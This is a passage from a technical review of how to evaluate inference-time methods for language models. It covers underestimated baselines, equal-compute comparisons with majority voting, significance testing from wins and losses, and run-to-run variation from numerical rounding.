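| Llama-3-8B, greedy score | 61.1% | 36.6% | 75.6% |
| TRACE-LD | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Chain of thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
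| Qwen2.5-7B, greedy score | 76.1% | 39.0% | 62.8% |
| TRACE-LD | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |
| Chain of thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

On TruthfulQA, chain of thought added 12 points for Llama and nothing for Qwen. This fits well with an explanation based on room to improve, since the gain from chain of thought shrinks steadily for both models as the greedy score rises. TRACE-LD's results don't fit that explanation, because its worst results were on HaluEval, where Llama had the most room to improve. A low baseline makes a large gain possible, but the method still has to correct the kind of error the model makes.

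The 12-point gain may be too high. It matches a run on 200 questions in which self-critique gained 12.5 points, but that gain fell to 3.1 points on the full set. Longer answers don't explain the 12-point gain, since a version of the prompt that asked for brief reasoning and a one- or two-sentence answer scored 75% with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones. But short answers also contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so a prompt that asked for one or two sentences without reasoning would have been a useful control.

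#### How far to trust the study

Sun worked alone and had to reimplement DoLa and ITI because the official code doesn't support Llama 3. A faulty reimplementation could explain a poor result, and the tables don't include a run that reproduces either method's original gain on an older model. Llama-3.3-70B was both a judge and one of the models tested. The main comparison has only 100 questions, and some numbers conflict. For example, Sun reports that contrastive decoding scores 66% at α = 0.1, higher than greedy decoding and temperature 0.3, but the main table includes only α = 0.5.

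The study therefore supports the claim that these gains are fragile more strongly than the claim that the methods never work on instruction-tuned models. It doesn't contradict the original results on weaker models.

### Baselines scored too low

A model can also seem to have a lot of room to improve because the evaluator ran it badly. The best-documented cases come from papers on reinforcement learning, which isn't an inference-time method because it changes the model's weights. Their baseline is the model before that training, run with some prompt, decoder and parser (the program that extracts the final answer). Mistakes in any of these three can lower the baseline in any comparison, including those of inference-time methods.

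In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind. They compared each paper's baseline score with the official score from Qwen, which developed the models, or with the standardised evaluations in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Most of the papers had reported baselines much lower than these reference scores. In quite a few cases, even the score after training was lower than the reference score for the same model before training.

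Chandak and colleagues list several possible causes: the prompt format, answer parsing, temperature, output limits and a lack of worked examples in the prompt. They compared published scores and guessed at the causes, so their analysis can't show how large the gains would be in a better set-up, which might also raise the scores after training. Experiments in two of the papers they examined help answer this question.

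#### Random rewards and a Latin prompt

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of which had nothing to do with correct answers. They started from a MATH500 score of 49.4%. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that critics put the true baseline at 64.3%. The choice between these baselines changes the gains considerably:

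| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Particular wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Answers chosen at random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the required format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column mixes two set-ups, so it is only a rough correction. An appendix by Shao and colleagues gives cleaner evidence, because it changes only the prompt for the same untrained model:

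| Prompt | MATH500 accuracy | Answers the parser could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Switching to the prompt from *A Sober Look* closes 12.2 of the 14.9 points between the two baselines, which leaves 2.7 points for temperature, parsing and any other differences.

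Part of the prompt's effect comes from making more answers readable to the parser. If unreadable answers all count as wrong, 62.6% of the readable answers were right with the default prompt. Applying that rate to the 93.1% of answers that were readable with the *Sober Look* prompt gives an accuracy of 58.3%, so format would explain about 9 points of its 12-point gain. By the same calculation, format would explain only 3 points of the 19-point gain from the Latin text. Shao and colleagues found that other random text didn't always help, so the Latin text was partly a lucky choice. In a blog post, the Spurious Rewards team report that asking the model to solve the problem in Python added 15.0 points.

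The models trained with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts all ended at similar scores, so a better prompt raised scores much more before training than after. If the model trained with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt also ended near 78.5%, training on correct answers added about 15 points with that prompt, roughly half the published gain.

The paper's main warning holds despite this criticism. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues state that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving their ability. The same rewards often produced no gains on Llama and OLMo models.

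#### One training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500 by training it on a single problem. As a control, they trained the model with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong. That model reached 65.0%, so learning the format accounts for up to 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained.

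Answer parsing made almost no difference. A judge model that searched for the correct answer anywhere in the untrained model's output found it in 35.8% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the parser. The untrained model often failed to reach the correct answer, rather than giving it in a format the parser missed, and about 40% of its outputs ended in repetition.

Temperature may have contributed to the gain, since Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding on MATH500, which makes loops more likely. They didn't test the untrained model on MATH500 at other temperatures, so how much temperature contributed is unknown.

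Their other experiments show how much the set-up can matter:

- Putting a solved example in the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on that example reached 79.2%, so the prompt alone gave 24.4 of the 28.2 points.
- The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% in its original 16-bit format and 39.6% when the training software saved it in 32-bit format before any training. The trained versions were in 32-bit format too, so some of the gain may come from numerical precision.
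- For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, training on one example added 4.4 points on average over six tests with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but only 1.4 with a limit of about 32,000. The longer limit helped the untrained model more.
- The example that took the 1.5-billion-parameter base model from 36.0% to 72.8% took its instruction-tuned version only from 73.4% to 74.6%.

#### Results that depend on the model

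Surprising gains from very little training may occur only with some combinations of model and test. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many of these gains appear only when the model is already strong on the task, measured by whether it can solve the problems in several tries. Standard reinforcement learning kept working on harder tasks.

Memorised test questions are another possible cause of a reported gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* warns that Qwen2.5 results on contaminated benchmarks may be unreliable. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond what the base model could do. An inference-time method could also benefit from memorised answers, so a gain measured with one Qwen model on MATH500 needs to be checked with a second model family and some new questions.

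### Checks on the set-up

The evaluator should make most of these checks on the baseline before running the method, while there is still no gain to protect.

- **Prompt template.** Try the developer's recommended prompt, the method's own prompt and one or two from other evaluations, then choose on separate questions. Include a prompt with a worked example if the model often ignores the format. If the baseline is still several points below the official score, find out why before going further.
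- **Parser.** Report the share of unreadable answers for both the baseline and the method. Read about 50 of the baseline's unreadable outputs to see whether they contain a correct answer, stop early or loop. Only the first problem calls for a better parser.
- **Output length.** If the baseline often reaches the shared token limit, repeat the comparison with a limit two to four times as long.
- **Judge.** Use two judges from different model families, neither of them the model under test, and at least two judging prompts. Hide which system wrote each answer. If the judges disagree about the direction of the gain, have people mark a random sample of the disputed answers, and publish the gain under each judge.

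## Matching the compute spent

Even with a good prompt, parser and judge, a comparison can be unfair because the method uses more compute than the baseline. A method that writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times, calls the model seven times, while a greedy answer takes one call. If the method scores higher, the criticism may have helped, or the extra attempts may have been enough. Greedy decoding can't make use of the extra calls, since seven greedy runs normally give the same answer.

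An evaluator can match self-consistency to a method's compute by adding samples to the vote until both use the same amount. Voting with equal compute is therefore the usual replacement for a single greedy answer as the baseline.

### What a vote does to the score

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. A vote of five is right when at least three samples are:

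10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Adding votes makes the model's more likely answer win more often, whether or not that answer is correct. At p = 60%, the majority of five votes is right about 68% of the time, and the majority of 15 about 79%. At p = 40%, the figures are 32% and 21%.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the samples. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, derive the threshold. Let c be the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. The right answer is the model's favourite when p > (1 − p)c, which means

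p > c / (1 + c)

If all wrong samples agree, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If they spread evenly over six answers, the threshold is 14%. With p = 40% and ties broken at random, a vote of five is right 32% of the time in the first case and about 60% in the second.

Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning mode on and off, and in all ten comparisons two wrong samples were more likely to match with it on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model after correction for the number of tests, so the plain vote remains a reasonable baseline.

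Adding more votes can also weaken a majority-vote baseline. Suppose a test has two-answer questions, and a single sample is correct 80% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the rest. One sample scores 62.5%, five votes score 67.4%, and 51 votes score about 62%, because accuracy on the easy questions levels off near 100% while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier work that found this rise and fall in practice.

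### Why the vote can differ from the greedy answer

When the answis a single token, a vote over many samples returns the most probable token, which greedy decoding finds in one call. Voting is therefore a poor use of compute on yes/no questions.

Reasoning problems are different because many solutions can lead to the same final answer. Suppose a model can start a problem in eight ways. One start has a probability of 30% and always leads to the wrong answer, 12. The other seven have a probability of 10% each and always lead to the right answer, 15. Greedy decoding takes the 30% start and answers 12. Sampling answers 15 on 70% of tries, so a majority vote over five samples is right 84% of the time.

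Since voting also replaces greedy decoding with sampling, the score of a single sample is needed to separate the two effects.

### Refinement and reflection at equal token cost

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of a model read and revise each other's answers, and acknowledged that this debate used more compute than other prompting techniques. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that debate did clearly worse than voting over an equal number of responses. They attributed debate's gains to having several answers to choose from rather than to self-correction. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) extended the budget comparison to seven reasoning strategies. Voting often won, but the results had no confidence intervals.

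Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated that comparison with paired statistics. Mirzaei tested every method on the same 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH500, using Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and counted every token a method generated, including critiques and checks. The baseline was voting. Mirzaei drew 16 samples per question at temperature 0.7 and used random subsets of them to estimate voting's accuracy with eight different numbers of samples, from 1 to 16. Linear interpolation between these points gives a curve of accuracy against tokens, so any method can be compared with voting at the same token count.

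The methods included these four:

- Self-Refine criticises and rewrites its answer three times.
- Reflexion reflects on its answer and retries if it judges the answer wrong. Mirzaei's forced version always retries three times.
- Best-of-8 draws eight samples and asks the same model to pick one.
- Debate has three copies of the model revise their answers over two rounds, then vote.

The table gives each method's gain over voting at equal token cost, in percentage points.

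| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-8 | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7 | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | −6.3 | −9.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −4.9 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1 | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.6 | – |
| 7B, MATH500 | −6.3 | −10.1 | −2.4 | – |

Debate scored 2.0 to 3.3 points above a single greedy answer in all four of its settings, so a paper with a greedy baseline would have reported a gain. On MATH500 with the 7B model, Self-Refine scored 66.7%, the same as greedy decoding, but used nearly five times as many tokens. Voting with the same token budget scored 73.0%.

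Mirzaei made 36 comparisons, including some with cheaper methods. No method was significantly better than voting. Ten results were significantly worse after a correction within each setting, but only two after a correction across all 36. The overall tendency to do worse than voting is more certain than the size of any one loss.

Mirzaei also made a cleaner comparison by counting votes over the same eight Best-of-8 answers that the model had judged. On the two smaller models, majority voting scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher than the model's own choice. On the 7B model, it scored only 1.3 to 2.0 points higher, which could be chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the 7B model's choice usually matched the majority answer. When the two differed and one was right, the majority answer was still usually the right one.

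The published version of Reflexion never retried on the smallest model, because the model labeled all its first answers correct. It looked fairly accurate for little compute because it gave only one answer per question. An evaluator who hadn't logged the retries would have credited reflection with that score.

Two features of the experiment favour voting. First, each call was limited to 1,024 tokens, and a vote can still succeed when a few samples are unfinished, while a method that relies on a single answer fails if that answer is cut off. On the 109 MATH500 questions that every method finished with the 7B model, Self-Refine's loss shrank to 4.5 points and Best-of-8 moved 2.7 points ahead, although those questions are also easier. Second, the tests have answers that a program can compare. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where no two samples match and a majority vote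 is impossible.

#### Debate, and a hidden limit on the baseline

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open models. Three agents debated for three rounds, so the control was a vote over nine samples. A single answer averaged 80.4% across four tasks, compared with 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting.

On GPQA, debate scored 0.6 points below voting when eight reasoning models had their full limit of 40,960 thinking tokens. Debate had initially led by 3.2 points because the software failed to recognise these models and limited them to 4,096 thinking tokens. The lower limit hurt voting more, because later rounds of a debate can build on other agents' answers and finish sooner.

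A similar limit may explain the strongest evidence for revision. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) gave voting and step-by-step refinement equal token limits, and refinement outperformed voting in 43 of 45 comparisons. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six refinement steps and 30.0% with six independent samples. Each step or sample could have at most 4,096 tokens. A solution that needs 10,000 tokens cannot fit into any independent sample, but refinement can continue it over three steps. Repeating the comparison with fewer, longer samples would show how much of the 46.7-point gap comes from the limit on each sample.

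### A method that wins with fewer tokens

*Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, CLR, that uses half of its calls for checking. The model writes several solutions and, for each one, lists five claims it depends on. In a second call for each solution, the model gets only the problem and the claims, and tries to refute the claims. The solution then counts for s⁵ of a vote, where s is the share of its claims that survive. One refuted claim leaves 0.8⁵ = 0.33 of a vote, so three solutions with no refuted claims outweigh five with one each (3.0 against 1.6).

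The table compares 32 solutions and 32 checks with a vote over 64 solutions. CMIMC, like HMMT, is a student mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Voting | CLR | Gain | CLR's tokens compared with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CMIMC 2025 | 77.5% | 82.2% | +4.7 | −37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 79.6% | −0.4 | −36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, CMIMC 2025 | 75.0% | 80.0% | +5.0 | −22% |
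| Gemma-4-12B, HMMT 2025 | 76.7% | 88.8% | +12.1 | +33% |

On the two GPT-OSS models, CLR scored higher with fewer tokens in seven of eight tests. The checks seem to explain the higher scores, since on GPT-OSS-20B they added 4.5 to 7.0 points to an unweighted vote over the same 32 solutions. But the tests are small, so 4.7 points on CMIMC is only about two problems.

CLR beat voting for Gemma when the two methods were matched on calls, not tokens. Xu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against tokens, and CLR still looked better for Gemma. They note that the curves for CLR and voting can cross at intermediate budgets, but give no token counts for the crossings. The closest result in the table is GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, where CLR used about 616,000 tokens per problem and voting used 968,000 for nearly the same score. Someone with a smaller budget would need to measure both methods at that budget.

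### When voting hurts small models

Voting can also be weaker than the greedy answer it replaced. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared greedy decoding with five-sample voting on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at 16-bit and 4-bit precision. They used 200 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500, and split voting's gain into two parts:

gain = share of wrong greedy answers corrected − share of right greedy answers spoiled

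On MATH500, voting with the 4-bit Qwen model corrected wrong answers on 4% of all questions but made correct answers wrong on 7%, so accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. This 3-point loss is only six questions from a single run, so it might not recur. In the other seven settings, voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7.0 points, though it still made correct answers wrong on 3% to 10.5% of all questions.

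In at least 80% of the cases where voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the wrong answer had no more than two of the five votes, and the correct answer was often among the other three. Decoding greedily first and voting only when confidence in the greedy answer appears low uses less compute. This rule skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of voting's accuracy, although the margin of error on the second figure is wide.

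*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports similar harm on hard science questions, again for small models. For stronger models, *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains from voting level off early because a single answer is usually already right. An equal-compute comparison should therefore show the greedy score as well as the voting score.

### Charging for the choice between answers

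Checking answers can take more compute than writing them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested a trained verifier that writes out its reasoning and checks each solution 32 times. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, it needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. A plot of accuracy against the number of solutions would leave out this extra compute.

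In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied small models, counted the dollar cost of every call, including calls that chose between answers. They tested five cheap models on 350 tasks and compared them with one answer from Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model. In one set-up, a cheap model wrote three answers and then picked one. The table shows the results for 100 programming tasks across the five models.

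| How the final program was chosen | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single program, with no choice | 419 |
| The model picks from three | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first program when the model returns no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public example tests | 453 |

Using the judge appeared to lower the score by 8.6 points, but most of that loss came from cases where it returned no usable choice and the system submitted nothing. Selecting with the public tests gave better results than selecting with the judge and cut the total cost by 12% to 49%. In mathematics, the judge produced 186 correct answers and a three-way vote produced 182, but voting cost 12% to 21% less.

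The comparison with Opus shows whether the extra compute is worth buying. These are the mathematics results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the cheap models:

| System | Correct, out of 60 | Cost per problem | Cost at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 | $0.026 |
| Flash, vote of three | 50 | $0.144 | $0.072 |
| Flash, judge picks from three | 52 | $0.176 | $0.088 |
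| Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 | $0.103 |

At DeepSeek's peak price, both of Flash's multi-answer systems cost more than Opus and score lower. At half price, roughly the off-peak rate, they are cheaper than Opus and reasonable for someone who can accept more errors. The budgets in this study were upper limits, so the methods' actual costs differ, and dollar figures are a better basis for comparison than budgets.

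### Which cost to match

| Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Calls | A short check counts as much as a long solution |
| Generated tokens | Reading is free, which favours debate and judges |
| All tokens | Reading costs as much as writing, although providers charge less for it |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic a model performs | Misses the slowness of writing one token at a time |
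| Money | Changes with the provider, discounts and stored prompts |
| Delay | Depends on the hardware and on how many calls can run at once |

Ferreira and colleagues found that debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as voting, but used 3.4 times as many when they included the text its agents read. Debate also took 1.6 times as long. Nguyen and colleagues counted the tokens each agent read and wrote against one fixed window, which puts debate at a greater disadvantage. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of their 980 settings, with the largest gaps in the smallest windows.

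Changes in FLOPs and price can also differ. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) estimates that letting a model think before a decision multiplies the FLOPs by 2.3 to 4.4 but the price by 6.5 to 15, assuming that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Contrastive decoding's second run adds FLOPs but no output tokens. Elapsed time differs even more from the other units. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked 14 models by efficiency on GSM8K, the ranking was nearly the same whether it used generated or total tokens (a correlation of 0.987), but it had little in common with a ranking by elapsed time (0.270).

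In *Thinking Before You Speak* (2025), the better method depends on the unit used to measure compute. The paper's method, TBYS, and a five-sample vote both scored 61% on MATH500. The dollar figures below multiply the published token counts by prices from two of the lists in the study with Opus, with no discount for stored prompts.

| Cost | TBYS | Vote of five | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens per question | 1,000 | 2,217 | TBYS |
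| All tokens per question | 19,163 | 15,552 | Voting |
| Running time, with voting as 100 | 52 | 100 | TBYS |
| 1,000 questions at Qwen3-Next's prices | $3.92 | $4.66 | TBYS |
| 1,000 questions at GLM-5's prices | $21.36 | $20.43 | Voting |

TBYS uses more input tokens and fewer output tokens, so it saves money only when an output token costs at least four times as much as an input token. This price ratio is 8 for Qwen3-Next and 3.2 for GLM-5.

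### A procedure for equal-cost comparisons

1. Log the input tokens, generated tokens, price and time of every call. Include hidden reasoning, failed calls, and every call to a verifier or judge that helps produce the answer. Leave out the judge that only marks the finished answers, since users won't run it.
2. Draw at least 16 plain samples per question at a tuned temperature. Use random subsets to plot voting's accuracy against cost, and mark the greedy answer at its own cost.
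3. Run the method at three or more budgets, for example with one, two and four rounds of revision, and plot its curve on the same chart. The gain at a given budget is the vertical distance between the curves. If they cross, report the cost at which they do.
4. Count the unfinished answers on both sides, and raise any limit that either side often hits.
5. If the method picks from several candidates, take a majority vote over those same candidates and subtract the cost of the judge. For code, try the public tests too. Decide in advance which answer to submit when the judge fails.
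6. Report how often each optional step ran, such as a retry or a second round.
7. Redraw the chart in money and in delay. If the method is meant to save money, add a single answer from a stronger model.

When answers can't be matched to count votes, as with essays or captions, the evaluator can draw the same number of samples from the baseline and use the method's own judge to pick one. The judge's compute then counts toward the totals for both the baseline and the method.

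## Deciding whether a difference exceeds the noise

A method's gain over a well-tuned baseline with the same budget may still be due to chance. Most tests have a few hundred questions at most, and another set of questions or another run would give a different gain. Sun's truthfulness study is a useful example because it reports the number of questions on which each method did better or worse than greedy decoding.

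### Counting wins and losses

When two systems answer the same questions, only the questions where one is right and the other wrong show which is better. A win is a question that the method gets right and the baseline gets wrong, and a loss is the reverse. With W wins and L losses on N questions, the gain is (W − L) / N.

If the method made no difference, each disagreement would be a coin toss between a win and a loss. W − L would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(W + L). The sign test compares the two:

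z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For the adapter TRACE-LD, z = (72 − 88) / √160 = −1.26. For self-critique, z = (68 − 43) / √111 = 2.37. The table lists these results next to Sun's p-values, which come from a bootstrap (repeatedly redrawing the questions at random).

| Method | Wins | Losses | Gain | Sign test p | Bootstrap p | 95% interval for the gain |
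|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 61 | 53 | +1.0 | 0.45 | 0.489 | −1.6 to +3.5 |
| TRACE-LD | 72 | 88 | −2.0 | 0.21 | 0.225 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Self-critique | 68 | 43 | +3.1 | 0.018 | 0.021 | +0.5 to +5.6 |

The two tests nearly agree because they use almost the same variance, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows. A reader can therefore check a published p-value, or calculate a missing one, from the wins and losses. The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus about 1.96 × √(W + L) / N.

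The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether the difference exceeds the noise. If we treated 61.1% and 64.1% as scores on two separate sets of 817 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points instead of 1.3, and self-critique's p-value would rise to 0.20.

Self-critique's result is also less certain than it looks. The table contains three comparisons, and dividing the 5% threshold by three, as in the min-p dispute, gives 1.7%. Self-critique's p-value of 2.1% is slightly above that. The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of judge, which heavily affected TRACE-LD's result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignore the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

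Related questions cause a similar problem. POPE has six questions per photograph, and a model that misreads the photograph may get several of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. For POPE, the evaluator should resample whole photographs rather than individual questions.

### The smallest detectable effect

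A non-significant result can mean that the method does nothing or that the test is too small. The smallest detectable effect separates the two cases. It is the smallest true gain that would give a significant result with a given probability (the test's power, usually set at 80%). At the 5% significance level and 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power).

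Sun puts this effect at 4.8 points, but gives the number of questions as 817 in one passage and 200 in another. The figure matches 817 questions, for which the standard error of the greedy score is √(0.611 × 0.389 / 817), or 1.71 points, and 2.8 times that is 4.8. This calculation uses the noise in one score to approximate the noise in a paired difference, a rule of thumb that Wang also recommends. Calculating from the actual wins and losses gives somewhat smaller values, 4.3 points for TRACE-LD and 3.6 for self-critique.

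The study can't show whether TRACE-LD is harmful. If the adapter lowered the score by 2 points, a test of this size would detect the loss only about a quarter of the time, and reaching 80% power would take roughly 3,800 questions. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it suggests that a gain of more than about 1 point is unlikely.

#### From +12 to +3.1

Self-critique gained 12 points on 100 questions and 3.1 on all 817. Selection explains part of the gap. If self-critique changed the verdict on 13.6% of questions, as it did on the full set, the standard error on 100 questions would be 3.7 points, and only a gain of about 7 points or more would be significant. A true gain of 3.1 points can reach that threshold only if chance more than doubles it. Significant gains on small tests therefore overstate the true gain.

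Luck is probably not the whole explanation, though. If the true gain were 3.1 points, a run on 200 questions would show a gain of 12 or more only about once in 100 tries. The 12.5-point gain on 200 questions means 25 more wins than losses, and the full benchmark, which includes those questions, had the same margin. If the marks were the same in both runs, the other 617 questions added no net wins. A random selection of 200 would almost never contain the entire margin, so the smaller sets may not have been typical, or something in the prompt or the judging may have changed. An evaluator who tries a method on a small set first should draw that set at random and leave its result out of the headline figure.

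### Greedy decoding is not fully repeatable

Two greedy runs can produce different texts because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, BF16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round 1.0 up to the next value, but adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves it unchanged.

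The order of additions depends on the graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the batch size, which is the number of prompts the server handles together. A hosted model's batch size changes with the load on the server, so other people's requests can alter a user's greedy answer, according to the AI company Thinking Machines (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt's greedy output changed from token 58 onwards when the prompt ran in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

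Rounding matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so greedy decoding chose a different word and all the text after it could change too. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. One small model's outputs diverged on 59 of 100 mathematics prompts, and in 30 of those cases the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. A long answer has more near-ties and more text left to change after each one. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that rounding moved token probabilities by similar amounts in models of different makes and sizes, so an unstable score is more likely to come from longer answers or a less confident model.

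#### How much scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of BF16 accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 1.6 |
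| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The first two models in the table are reasoning models with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the others had a limit of 2,048. The first model's standard deviation on AIME is 9.2 points, so two greedy runs on different set-ups would typically differ by about 13 points (9.2 × √2). With 32-bit numbers, no standard deviation in the table would exceed 0.23.

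Other work from 2025 and 2026 found changes of several sizes:

- Du and colleagues found that switching between BF16 and FP16 changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of GSM8K prompts for Qwen2.5-3B. That is about the share of verdicts that TRACE-LD changed on TruthfulQA (160 of 817). Code was far steadier: on HumanEval, the same model's programs passed or failed alike 97.6% of the time, although only 26.2% of the texts were identical.
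- Three runs of Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 0 scored 22.8%, 24.8% and 26.2% on a puzzle test in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026).
- *Free Draft-and-Verification* (2025) presents a way to speed up decoding that should leave the output unchanged. It still scored 1.6 points above its baseline on MATH500, a gain that the paper attributes to rounding.
- *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites a comparison of five inference engines, the programs that run a model, in which the engine alone moved scores by up to 16.6 points.

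Running the method and the baseline with the same engine, GPU, number format and batch size removes the systematic part of these differences. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compares engines, applies the chat template outside the engine so that differences in prompts aren't mistaken for differences in decoding. It is unclear which batch size is best, because Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches and Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones.

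Runs can be made exactly repeatable, but they take longer. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for single greedy runs, which roughly doubles memory use and running time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that slows SGLang by about 34% on average. But because a repeatable run resolves each near-tie the same way every time, we can't learn from it whether the score would hold if the near-ties were resolved differently.

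An easy way to estimate the noise is to run the baseline twice with different batch sizes and count wins and losses between the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares a model with itself. If the two baseline runs differ by 2 points, a method's 2-point gain is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Thirty-question tests

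Sampling adds its own noise, and small tests suffer most. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports scores for nine models with 20 random seeds each, at temperature 0.8. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points between seeds on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. (The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the largest must be ranges.)

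The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware, even after averaging over seeds. For S1.1-7B, switching from one evaluation program to another lowered the score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

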